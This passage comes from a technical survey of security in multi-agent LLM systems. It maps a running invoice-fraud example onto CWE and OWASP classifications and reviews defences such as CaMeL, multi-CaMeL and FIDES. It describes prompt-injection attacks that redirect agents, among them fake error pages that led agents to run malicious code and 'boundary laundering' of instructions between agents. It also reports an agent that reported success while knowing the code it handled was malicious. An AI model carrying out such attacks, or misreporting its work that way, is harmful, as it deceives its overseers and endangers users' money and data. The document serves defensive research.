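and nothing else. Capabilities enforce this limit whatever the model produces, but the model still chooses within it. A firm can therefore reduce *H*. Its code could start a separate run for each invoice and supply the merchant's credential only after the warehouse system has recorded the delivery. The model could then refuse or delay a payment, but it could not make one too early.

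This works if code can determine the necessary authority before the model reads anything from outside, which isn't possible for some tasks. In the software experiment by Louck and colleagues, the user asks for a suitable package and the agent has to find its name in the registry. Requiring the name to come from the user would block the task, but allowing any name in the registry would also allow the attacker's package. Louck and colleagues distinguish this case from a confused deputy, because the agent acts for its own user and chooses among options the user has authorised.

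An ordinary program can also choose the wrong capability if it holds several and selects one by a name in the request, which recreates the confused deputy problem that Hardy described. A programmer can remove that lookup, but developers often use a model precisely so that it can choose based on what it reads. Agents are ordinary confused deputies when they hold authority that their task does not require, but the comparison explains less when they need several capabilities and choose the wrong one.

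The four CWE entries have the same limit. CWE-250 does not apply if the payment agent needs both credentials at once. The payment service made every check correctly, which rules out CWE-862 and CWE-863. The payment agent also did not conceal who had made a request. CWE-807 is the closest match if the model's choice of credential counts as a security decision that relies on untrusted input.

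## Model output that decides what the program does next

When the payment agent's model picked a credential, it also decided that the payment would happen at that moment. This is an example of *model-mediated control flow*, in which a model's output decides which step, tool or agent runs next. By contrast, a conventional invoice program, reduced to four functions, could look like this:

```
invoice = read(email)
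if check(invoice) == "passed":
    pay(invoice)
else:
    hold(invoice)
```

The email may affect the result of the check, but the program always runs `check` before `pay`. With a model as orchestrator, the code looks more like this:

```
context = [instructions]
repeat:
    step = model(context)
    if step == "finish":
        stop
    result = run(step)
    context = context + [result]
```

Here `step` names one of the four functions and the values to pass to it. The rule that `check` comes before `pay` exists only as a sentence in the instructions, such as "check every invoice before paying it", and the code does not enforce it. If the model names one function at each step, three steps allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, of which the conventional program allows two.

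Developers let the model decide what the program does next because they can't foresee every case. An invoice may arrive in a foreign currency, or from a supplier that has just merged with another. A conventional program needs a branch for each possibility, while the model can choose a sensible next step from the same four functions.

The thief can exploit that freedom by claiming that the firm's auditors checked this invoice on Monday. The intake agent reports the claim, and the orchestrator's model treats the invoice as needing no further check and names the payment agent next. That output is well formed, because it names an existing agent, and permitted, because the orchestrator may send work to the payment agent. But it is the wrong choice, and it skips the check that would have exposed the false claim. An honest mistake can have the same effect. For instance, a clerk's note about last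 month's invoice could lead the model to treat this one as already checked.

The signed handoff would stop this payment if the payment agent accepted instructions only from the checking agent. But the checking agent's model also decides whether to query the supplier database, so it could write "amount matches order 5520" without running a query, and the code would still sign the message.

### Five entries and a skipped check

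CWE-78 and CWE-94 cover output that another component runs as a command or as code. Suppose the intake agent converts attachments with an operating system command and lets the model supply the file name. A semicolon in the name could start a second command, which is CWE-78, and the fix is to pass the name as a separate argument. CWE-94 applies if the agent runs code the model has written. Neither entry describes the skipped check, because "payment agent" is only a name from a list and no component runs it as a command or as code.

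CWE-470, a closer match, covers programs that let outside input select which code to run without excluding the wrong choices. An orchestrator has this weakness if it looks up the model's answer among all the functions in the program, including ones the developer never meant to offer, such as a function that deletes suppliers. A list of permitted functions fixes this, but it would not prevent the failure here, because the list has to include the payment agent, which was the right code to run but ran too early.

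CWE-841 best describes the skipped check. It covers products that require actions in a certain order but don't enforce that order, such as a web shop that lets a customer open the order confirmation page without having paid. The remedy is to keep the state of the process in ordinary code. In the invoice system, the code would record each database comparison and `pay` would refuse any invoice without one, so the model could not cause a payment by naming `pay` too early.

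The remedy requires the developer to know the necessary order in advance, and it doesn't make the check correct. Suppose a thief writes as "Verhoeven Packing". The checking agent can query the database, find Verhoeven Packaging and wrongly judge that the two names belong to the same company, even though every step ran in the right order.

MITRE's *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, seems made for such cases. It covers products that don't sufficiently check a model's output against their "intended security, content, or privacy policy". MITRE lists "unpredictable agent invocation" among the consequences, which describes the orchestrator's mistake well. If the firm's policy requires a check before every payment, CWE-1426 covers the skipped check. It also covers the case of the two company names if the policy forbids payments to strangers, but the developer needs a way to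 detect that the model has misjudged a name. The listed mitigations include running the model without privileges and, as under CWE-1427, monitoring its output.

MITRE's AI working group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it quickly, intending to add to it later. In version 4.17, MITRE discourages using it as a label, although it is a base entry. Analysts should first look for a better-known cause, such as CWE-94 when a component executes the output. GCVE's *CWE-1426 Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities under it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* separates unsafe handling of output from *overreliance*, which means depending too much on output that may be inaccurate or inappropriate. The misjudged company name is a case of overreliance, and none of the five CWE entries describes how a developer can prevent it.

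### Web pages that redirect a group of agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested how easily outside text can change which agent acts next. They used AutoGen, MetaGPT and a similar framework, Crew AI. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to open a web page. The page imitated an error message, which led the agents to download and run a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer.

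The table shows how often, in per cent, the system ran that program. "Older injections" are three texts from earlier research, and "direct request" means the user openly asked for the malicious action. AutoGen appears three times because it has several ways to choose the next agent.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
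| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 0 | 26 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | – | 1 |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 1 | 6 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 50 |

The paper reports averages across models of 45% to 64%, although the plain means of these figures run from about 49% to 77%. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user asked for it directly, but ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request came through the web page. This is likely because an error message looks like a normal obstacle, which developers want agents to work around.

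In the round-robin version, the agents took turns in a fixed order, and the attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The fixed order didn't stop each agent's model from choosing what to do in its turn. One agent's refusal didn't protect the system either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noticed that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

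Triedman and colleagues consider this a new kind of attack because it targets the reports that agents use to coordinate. That seems overstated, since text from a web page still makes models follow an instruction that nobody authorised. Three older texts failed, which shows that they were poorly suited to these systems. The models date from 2024, and the team ran each combination of settings only ten times, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

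### Searching agent code for dangerous routes

A conventional scanner follows the calls that a programmer wrote, but in the orchestrator's loop, `run(step)` can lead to any tool. Santra and colleagues tested scanners on 14 agents in which they had planted routes that leak a secret. They scored each scanner from 0 to 1 on how completely it reconstructed each route, including the secret, the functions it passed through and the point where the secret left. Semgrep scored 0.265 and Pysa 0.342. Pysa's score fell to 0.225 when the team configured it to treat the model as a function that passes data straight through.

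ACaM, the team's own analyser, scored 0.980, compared with 0.903 for the best approach that used only a language model. Once data from one tool reaches the agent's model, ACaM treats every tool that model can call as a possible next recipient. ACaM establishes as many facts as it can from the code by conventional analysis and uses a language model only for the remaining questions, such as whether a condition in the code checks a user's privileges. The language model's output cannot override those facts.

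On 24 agents that the researchers had annotated by hand, ACaM reached a precision of 0.980 (the share of its findings that were correct) and a recall of 0.991 (the share of the true answers that it found). Both figures measure how well ACaM identified what each component can do, such as read a secret or execute generated code, rather than how well it found vulnerabilities.

For vulnerabilities, the team ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents and found these routes:

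| Class | Routes |
|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 1,692 |
| Code execution | 107 |
| SQL injection | 64 |
| Exposed secrets or credentials | 16 |
| Missing or faulty access control | 15 |
| Requests to addresses an attacker chooses | 6 |
| Scripts that run in a viewer's browser | 4 |
| Other | 16 |

Nobody knows how many routes exist in these agents, so the team could not calculate precision or recall. The researchers manually reviewed the 123 routes for code execution and exposed secrets and confirmed that all of them exist in the code. A language model judged the rest and accepted 99.4% of the candidates rated high and 98.4% of those rated medium, so it filtered out very little. The large number for prompt injection is to be expected because so many agents read outside text. A skipped check would probably fall under "Other", which includes tools that the model can chain without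 restriction and ways around safeguards.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

A system can protect the checking step by having the model write the whole plan before it receives any outside text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) does this with two models and an interpreter that runs the plan.

1. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or other outside data. It writes the plan as a short Python program.
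2. The interpreter runs that program. Results from tools go into variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. If the plan needs information from free text, it calls a *quarantined model*. This model reads the text but has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they describe data and don't grant access to a resource as Hardy's did.
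5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the values and their records with the operator's policy, and it blocks calls that violate the policy.

For the invoice system, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = read_mail("latest invoice")
invoice = quarantined_model("get supplier, amount, account", email)
record  = look_up(invoice.supplier)
if invoice.account == record.account:
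    pay(record.account, invoice.amount)
else:
    hold(invoice)
```

The claim about the auditors reaches only the quarantined model, and no text in the email can remove the comparison of accounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the system follows only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information.

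The thief can still influence which branch the program takes by naming one account or another in the email, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. An injected instruction could also make the quarantined model return 84,000 euros instead of 8,400. The plan would then run as written and pay too much, unless the operator's policy compared the amount with the order.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 attacker goals.

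### The guarantee stops at the next agent

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator's plan had it copy the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They ran CaMeL without an operator's policy, and a suitable policy could have blocked the email.

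They also argue that the problem is general for systems in which agents call one another as tools. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some tool in the system returns data from an untrusted source.
2. The agent that holds this tool has either an agent below it or an agent above it.
3. If there is an agent below, some user request will lead the first agent to use the tool and then write an instruction that depends on the result.
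4. If there is an agent above, some request will lead that agent to collect the result and put it into a second instruction.
5. In both cases an agent makes its plan after reading untrusted data, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that agents can pass any result into any later instruction, which is normally true if they exchange free text. The team's fix, *multi-CaMeL*, prevents this. Each call to another agent has one field for the instruction and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data field. This resembles a parameterised database query, which also keeps instructions separate from data.

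The team then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. The team did not adapt the attacks to the defence, so an attacker who did so might succeed more often against any of these systems.

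On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, single-agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the lost tasks needed an action that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result, and by then the plan was fixed.

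In other failed tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or date and returned data for a similar one. The calling agent's plan didn't anticipate this, so the calling agent carried on with the wrong data. An ordinary agent would have read the reply and had a chance to notice. Fixing the plan in advance stops outside text from removing a check, but the model also can't add one that it didn't think of at the start.

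### FIDES labels the data

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, lets the model choose its steps as it goes but restricts what it can do after reading untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to every message, tool result and value. For integrity, the label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The operation ⊔, called a *join*, gives the label of anything made from two pieces of data:

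T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U.

Before an important tool call, the code joins the call's label with the labels of the values in it. The call goes ahead only if the result is T.

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay Verhoeven's latest invoice. The request is trusted, the supplier database is trusted and the email is not. If the agent reads all three, its context has the label

T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U.

Everything the model then produces is also U, so the code blocks the transfer, even to the correct account. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The context keeps the label T ⊔ T = T. The model can now call the transfer tool in two ways:

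- With the account and the amount from the database, the labels give T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T, and the bank receives the order.
- With the account from the email, they give T ⊔ U ⊔ T = U, and the code blocks the call.

This result depends on the clerk naming the supplier. If the agent took the name from the email and looked it up, FIDES would also label the database row U, because the email's sender would have chosen which row the agent fetched. In the firm's usual process, every payment starts with an email from outside, so the process would stop at the transfer unless the firm made an exception.

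Labels can also protect secrets by recording who may read each piece of data. A join of two labels keeps only the people who appear in both. If Verhoeven and the accounts staff may read one price list, and a competitor and the accounts staff may read another, then only the accounts staff may read a text that draws on both. The code would block an email sending that text to Verhoeven.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the check before each call, FIDES and the other designs compared all let attacks through, so hiding text in variables was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. These results are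 from 2025, and newer models may work better under the restrictions, as they did with CaMeL's.

Costa and colleagues also explain which tasks become difficult. They call a task *data independent* if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Let *D* be the possible states of the data and *S*(*d*) the set of sequences that solve the task in state *d*. The task is data independent if

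⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, for all *d* in *D*.

Forwarding the three latest emails is a data-independent task because the agent knows which tools it needs without reading the emails. To complete today's items on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list before it knows which tools it needs. FIDES lets the model read the contents of a variable in such cases, but the context then becomes untrusted and the code blocks important tool calls.

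As a compromise, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as a yes-or-no question. The operator may let the answer affect an important call, reasoning that an attacker controls only one bit. That limit is reasonable for many tasks. In the invoice system, however, the question might be whether finance has approved the new account, and a false "yes" would be enough for the theft to succeed.

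### Correct steps and a wrong judgement

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to define what a secure agent must guarantee from the user's request to the final action. They trace failures to untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four required properties, three for the ways data can cause harm and one for tools.

| Property | Failure it rules out | Rating for CaMeL |
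|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | The agent follows an instruction from the email | Full |
| Data flow integrity | A customer's bank details end up in a message to a stranger | Full |
| Judgment integrity | Flattering or false text sways the agent's decision | None |
| Tool integrity | A tool secretly does more than its description states | None |

The "full" rating for instruction integrity is too generous for systems of several agents, as the experiment with the job applicants shows. But the low rating for judgment integrity identifies a real gap. Qu and colleagues define the property as follows. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside data that the agent must read, *J* its decision, and *δ* added text that doesn't change the right answer. Then

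*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means inserting the text into the data. The thief's sentence about the auditors is such a *δ*, because it doesn't make the new account Verhoeven's. An agent with judgment integrity would make the same decision with or without it.

No existing defence guarantees this property. Code can keep an instruction away from the planning model, but a model that reviews a paper or compares two suppliers has to read the text that might mislead it. Qu and colleagues therefore present it as a goal for future designs.

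Even as a goal, the equation is incomplete, because it requires only that the added text make no difference to the decision, not that the decision be right. An agent that paid every invoice without looking at it would satisfy the equation. So would an agent that mistook Verhoeven Packing for Verhoeven Packaging regardless of what else the email contained. When a decision depends on a single fact, such as whether two account numbers match, the firm can use ordinary code to compare them. Whether two similar names belong to the same company is harder to reduce to a rule, and a firm that leaves this to a model has to limit the damage one wrong answer can do.

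## Classifications written for LLM and agent systems

If the checking agent mistakes Verhoeven Packing for Verhoeven Packaging, the developer will find little in CWE beyond CWE-1426, which MITRE discourages using as a label. Several organisations have written separate lists for AI systems, some specifically for agents. These lists contain different kinds of entry, because a single event can involve a mistake, an attack, a risk and a failure.

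### What each list classifies

The table shows where each list would put the email that tells the intake agent to record a thief's account as confirmed.

| List | What an entry describes | Heading for the email |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A mistake in a product | CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | Prompt injection, indirect |
| NIST AI 100-2 | An attack on a machine-learning system | Indirect prompt injection |
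| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A risk to an application that contains a model | Prompt Injection |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A risk to a system in which models act | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
| Microsoft's taxonomy of agentic failure modes | A way in which an agent system fails | Cross-domain prompt injection |

The classifications have similar headings because people use "prompt injection" for the attack, the risk and the weakness. They differ more in how they treat errors that involve no attacker. If a firm's checking agent accidentally drops "probably" from a clerk's note, the firm has a mistake to fix, but ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 have no category for it because they cover attacks.

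ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under *tactics*, the goals an attacker has at each stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out. A team testing the invoice system could use it to decide which attacks to try. It is less useful for choosing a repair, because different mistakes can let the same technique succeed. The supplier's email might lead to a theft because the intake agent holds a bank credential (CWE-250) or because the payment agent never checks who may order a payment (CWE-862).

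NIST AI 100-2 covers adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. The March 2025 edition covers generative models separately from models that predict or classify. A forged handoff is mostly outside its scope because the same forgery would work against a conventional payment program. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* compared about 128,000 CVE records with NIST's categories. About 1.57% of the records concerned AI, and two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. About 0.52% of all records involved adversarial attacks, and some of NIST's categories had too few examples to study properly.

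Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, published its taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents can make worse. The new failures include agent impersonation and agent flow manipulation, in which an attacker interferes with the sequence of steps the agents follow. Microsoft put loss of data provenance among the older failures.

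Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same people and documents. The review board for OWASP's agentic list includes Apostol Vassilev of NIST and two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, according to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's announcement of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Microsoft's taxonomy also refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents.

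### A ranking by vote and by incident

OWASP's list for LLM applications is a ranking that practitioners decided by vote in every edition before 2026. In the 2026 edition, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the vote carried 75% of the weight and data on 6,639 incidents carried the other 25%. OWASP took the incident data from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI.

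A hypothetical calculation shows how much these weights allow the data to change. Suppose practitioners and data each rate a risk from 0 to 10, and let

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × data.

A risk with a vote of 9 and a data rating of 2 scores 7.25, while one with a vote of 3 and a data rating of 9 scores only 4.5. The data can therefore move an entry up or down somewhat but rarely overturn a strong vote. The project's leaders intended this because they did not want one unusual year of incidents to outweigh practitioners' judgement.

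These are eight of the ten places:

| Place in 2026 | Entry | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | None, but it now includes instructions hidden in images or audio |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | None |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | Up from sixth |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Down one |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Down one |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Up four |
| 7 | Misinformation | Up two |
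| 10 | Output Handling | Down from fifth |

OWASP also widened System Prompt Leakage and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure.

Prompt injection stayed first even though the databases hold few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which firms work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be partly true, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if injection rarely succeeded. The count may also be low because incidents are poorly recorded. For example, AppOmni's account of the injection attack on ServiceNow's agents gives no CVE number.

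Misinformation had the opposite mismatch, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. OWASP uses the word broadly, for model output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but sounds believable to people or other agents. The project's leaders warn that systems now use such output to call tools, authorise actions and coordinate agents.

The leaders also limit the list to models used as components inside an application. Once the model "becomes an actor", with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems, they assign the risk to the agentic list. By that rule the invoice system belongs entirely to the agentic list, because its payment agent can move money. But Excessive Agency is about how much a model can do on its own, and OWASP's explanation of Misinformation explicitly mentions coordination between agents. A developer of the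 invoice system who used only the agentic list would miss both entries.

### Ten risks for agents

OWASP released the agentic list in December 2025, with contributions from hundreds of people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present its ten entries as responses to incidents and give an example for six of them.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent | EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot |
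| ASI02, Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acts far beyond its intended rights | None |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
| ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads to the running of code | AutoGPT, an early agent program |
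| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious content changes later behaviour | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | None |
| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
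| ASI10, Rogue Agents | An agent conceals things or acts on aims of its own | Replit, a coding agent |

The table mixes attacks (goal hijacking), design mistakes (insecure communication) and consequences (cascading failure), so one event can correctly fall under several headings. If an attacker forges a handoff (ASI07) and three agents act on it in turn, the result is also a cascading failure (ASI08). This overlap is acceptable in a list meant to alert developers to dangers, but it makes the headings a poor basis for counting incidents, because two analysts could count the same incident differently.

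### ASI07 in detail

ASI07 applies when agents exchange messages without adequate authentication, integrity protection, confidentiality or authorisation. OWASP includes messages sent through shared memory or a message queue, as well as those sent over direct connections. Each of the main attacks listed under ASI07 has a counterpart in the invoice system, and CWE has an entry for the mistake that allows it.

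| Attack under ASI07 | In the invoice system | Closest CWE entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A program sends a handoff as the "checking agent" | CWE-306 or CWE-346 |
| Tampering | Someone changes the account number on the way | CWE-353, CWE-354 or CWE-924 |
| Replay | Someone sends a genuine handoff a second time | CWE-294 |
| Downgrade | The payment agent accepts an older message format without signatures | CWE-757, on choosing a weaker protection than both sides support |
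| Forged description | A stranger's agent registers as a checking agent and receives invoices | CWE-346 |
| Eavesdropping | Someone reads suppliers' bank details from the connection | CWE-319, on sending sensitive data unencrypted |

The protections OWASP recommends are also mostly familiar: encrypted connections, signed messages, protection against replay, and a trustworthy register of agents. The signed handoff already provides most of these. OWASP further advises developers to strictly define each message's fields and check its text for hidden or altered instructions.

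Those last two measures go beyond checking the sender. A strict message format could separate confirmed facts from a supplier's claims, but only if the developer thought to require it. ASI07 therefore covers the false approval only marginally.

ASI07 is still useful as a reminder to protect the messages between agents. A developer who thinks of the intake and payment agents as parts of one program may never consider doing so. To fix the problem, the developer needs the more precise CWE entries, because a missing signature and an unverified one require different changes to the code.

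### How AI entries reached CWE

CWE added an entry on machine learning in 2018, well before chatbots became common. The entry, CWE-1039, covers programs that recognise things such as images or speech and that an attacker can mislead with altered input. For instance, a few stickers on a road sign might make a car's camera read it as a different sign.

The work on language models came later, mostly through the Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which members of the CWE and CVE communities set up. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, the group's task is to find and fix gaps where CWE doesn't adequately cover AI-related weaknesses. Its scope therefore includes gaps that concern agents.

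In July 2024 MITRE added "AI/ML" to the technologies that an entry can name, according to its *Schema Differences between Version 7.1 and Version 7.2* (2024). It published CWE-1426, on unvalidated model output, the same month. CWE-1427, on prompt injection, took longer. According to the history in GCVE's copy of the entry, one contributor proposed such an entry in March 2023 and another in August 2023. MITRE used parts of both proposals, and the working group discussed the draft over several meetings before MITRE published it in November 2024.

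The group also worked on older entries. Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helps lead the group, reports that MITRE added AI-related examples to entries such as SQL injection, path traversal and code injection. This fits MITRE's view that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from ordinary weaknesses.

The newest of the four AI entries, CWE-1434, arrived with MITRE's version 4.18 in September 2025. It covers products whose settings make a generative model produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs. One such setting is the *temperature*, which controls how often software picks a less likely token. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

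P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *j*. Suppose the intake agent is copying an account number and only two digits are possible at one position, the correct 7 with a score of 4 and a wrong 1 with a score of 1. At *T* = 1 the software picks the wrong digit about 4.7% of the time, and at *T* = 2 about 18.2%. A high temperature may be harmless in a program that suggests slogans, but here it could send money to the wrong account. CWE-1434 gives the developer a specific thing to change, which CWE-1426 often does not.

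### The AI view and version 5.0

In April 2026, with CWE version 4.20, MITRE gathered the weaknesses most relevant to AI products into View 1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The view lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE.

| Group in the view | Entries |
|---|---|
| Specific to AI | CWE-1039, CWE-1426, CWE-1427, CWE-1434 |
| Injection and output to other components | CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-79, CWE-94, CWE-95, CWE-116, CWE-1336 |
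| Files, stored data and web requests | CWE-22, CWE-434, CWE-502, CWE-918 |
| Privileges and authorisation | CWE-250, CWE-862 |

MITRE uses only two groups, AI-specific and general, and lists three of the four AI-specific entries in both. The table further divides the general entries by subject.

None of the 17 definitions specifically concerns a handoff, a tool call or a message between agents. The nearest is CWE-116, Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output, which covers a product that prepares a structured message for another component but fails to preserve the message's structure. The handoff in the invoice system puts each field on a new line. A thief could submit an invoice that gives the supplier's name as "Verhoeven Packaging", followed by a line break and "Checks: finance approved the new account". Code that copied this name unchanged into the handoff would create a false "Checks"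 field, and the checking agent's code would then sign the whole message. Encoding line breaks inside values prevents this, whether or not the system uses a language model.

MITRE lists OWASP's term "Excessive Agency" as another term for CWE-250. CWE-250 is about privileges, while OWASP's category also includes an agent that has suitable privileges but may act without a person's approval. An analyst who treated the two as synonyms might reduce the payment agent's privileges and leave out the approval step.

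The view's omissions matter more for the invoice system. The view leaves out CWE-345 and all the entries on forged, altered or repeated handoffs. It also leaves out CWE-441, which covers an intermediary that hides a request's origin, and CWE-807 and CWE-841, the nearest matches for the false approval and the skipped check. A developer who used the view as a checklist would examine prompts, outputs and privileges but might never consider who sent a message. MITRE does not claim that the view is complete and expects to update it often. Part of the difficulty, according to a research note, is that people still struggle to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, because most research has concentrated on attacks or on how AI systems are built.

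CWE version 5.0 raised the number of weaknesses to 956 and changed how MITRE can describe them. Most relevant to AI, an entry can now refer to phases in the life of an AI product as well as ordinary software phases such as design and implementation. In CWE-1427, "AI: Training" marks the point where developers may fail to prepare a model for malicious input, and "AI: Prompting" marks the point where testers can try known attacks. Both phases concern a single model, so a developer would still have to explain in words that a weakness arises when one agent summarises work for another.

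Version 5.0 also lets MITRE state how two related entries differ, such as in the resource they concern. The new "Overlaps" relation links two entries that partly cover the same weaknesses when neither is a narrower version of the other. MITRE expects such cases to be uncommon. The relation works in both directions, so if CWE-1426 overlaps with CWE-94 on model-written code, each entry would point to the other. Once MITRE adds these links, they could help analysts of agent failures considerably, since several of the invoice examples fit two or three entries. Older tools may not benefit at all, because version 4.21, which MITRE issued in parallel for tools that use the previous format, generally includes the new kinds of information only as notes.

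MITRE added 16 weaknesses in CWE version 5.0. One of them, CWE-1461, concerns differences between a simulated chip design and the finished implementation. It is unclear whether any of the other 15 concerns handoffs, tools or messages between agents. The older entries closest to authenticity between agents are CWE-346, CWE-347, CWE-348, CWE-349 and CWE-351. MITRE's comparison of version 5.0 with the earlier version shows no change to their names, descriptions or relations.

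CWE-1461 shows how a missing weakness can be added to the CWE list. A temporary group of 26 people from chip companies, universities and government wrote and revised the entry over a long period. In September 2026, MITRE launched a group to bring together its separate work on software, hardware, AI and other fields. A weakness in how agents pass on claims would suit this group because it involves both a model's behaviour and the design of an ordinary message format.

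### The invoice failures in each list

According to ReversingLabs, the guide to OWASP's 2026 LLM list links the list's risks to CWE, ATLAS, NIST's work and the agentic list. These links help a reader move between the lists, but they don't show whether a heading fits a particular failure. The table below applies CWE and the two OWASP lists to the variants of the invoice example. The matches are judgement calls, and "none" means no heading describes the central fault.

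| Variant | CWE | OWASP agentic list | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forges a handoff | CWE-306 or CWE-346 | ASI07, perhaps also ASI03 | None |
| Someone alters the account number on the way | CWE-353, CWE-354 or CWE-924 | ASI07 | None |
| Someone repeats a genuine handoff | CWE-294 | ASI07 | None |
| The checking agent drops "not checked" from a false claim | CWE-501 and CWE-807 for the conditions around it | None, though ASI08 fits the effect | Misinformation |
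| The email's instruction spreads from one agent to the next | CWE-1427 for each agent | ASI01, perhaps also ASI08 | Prompt Injection |
| A tool description contains an instruction | CWE-829, perhaps also CWE-1427 | ASI04 and ASI01 | Supply Chain and Prompt Injection |
| The intake agent holds a credential that can move money | CWE-250 | ASI03 | Excessive Agency |
| The payment agent pays at the intake agent's request | CWE-441, CWE-862 or CWE-863 | ASI03 | Excessive Agency, loosely |
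| The payment agent uses a valid credential too early | CWE-807, loosely | ASI02 | Excessive Agency, loosely |
| The orchestrator skips the check | CWE-841, perhaps also CWE-1426 | ASI01 if an instruction caused it, otherwise none | Misinformation |
| The checking agent confuses two companies | CWE-1426 | None | Misinformation |

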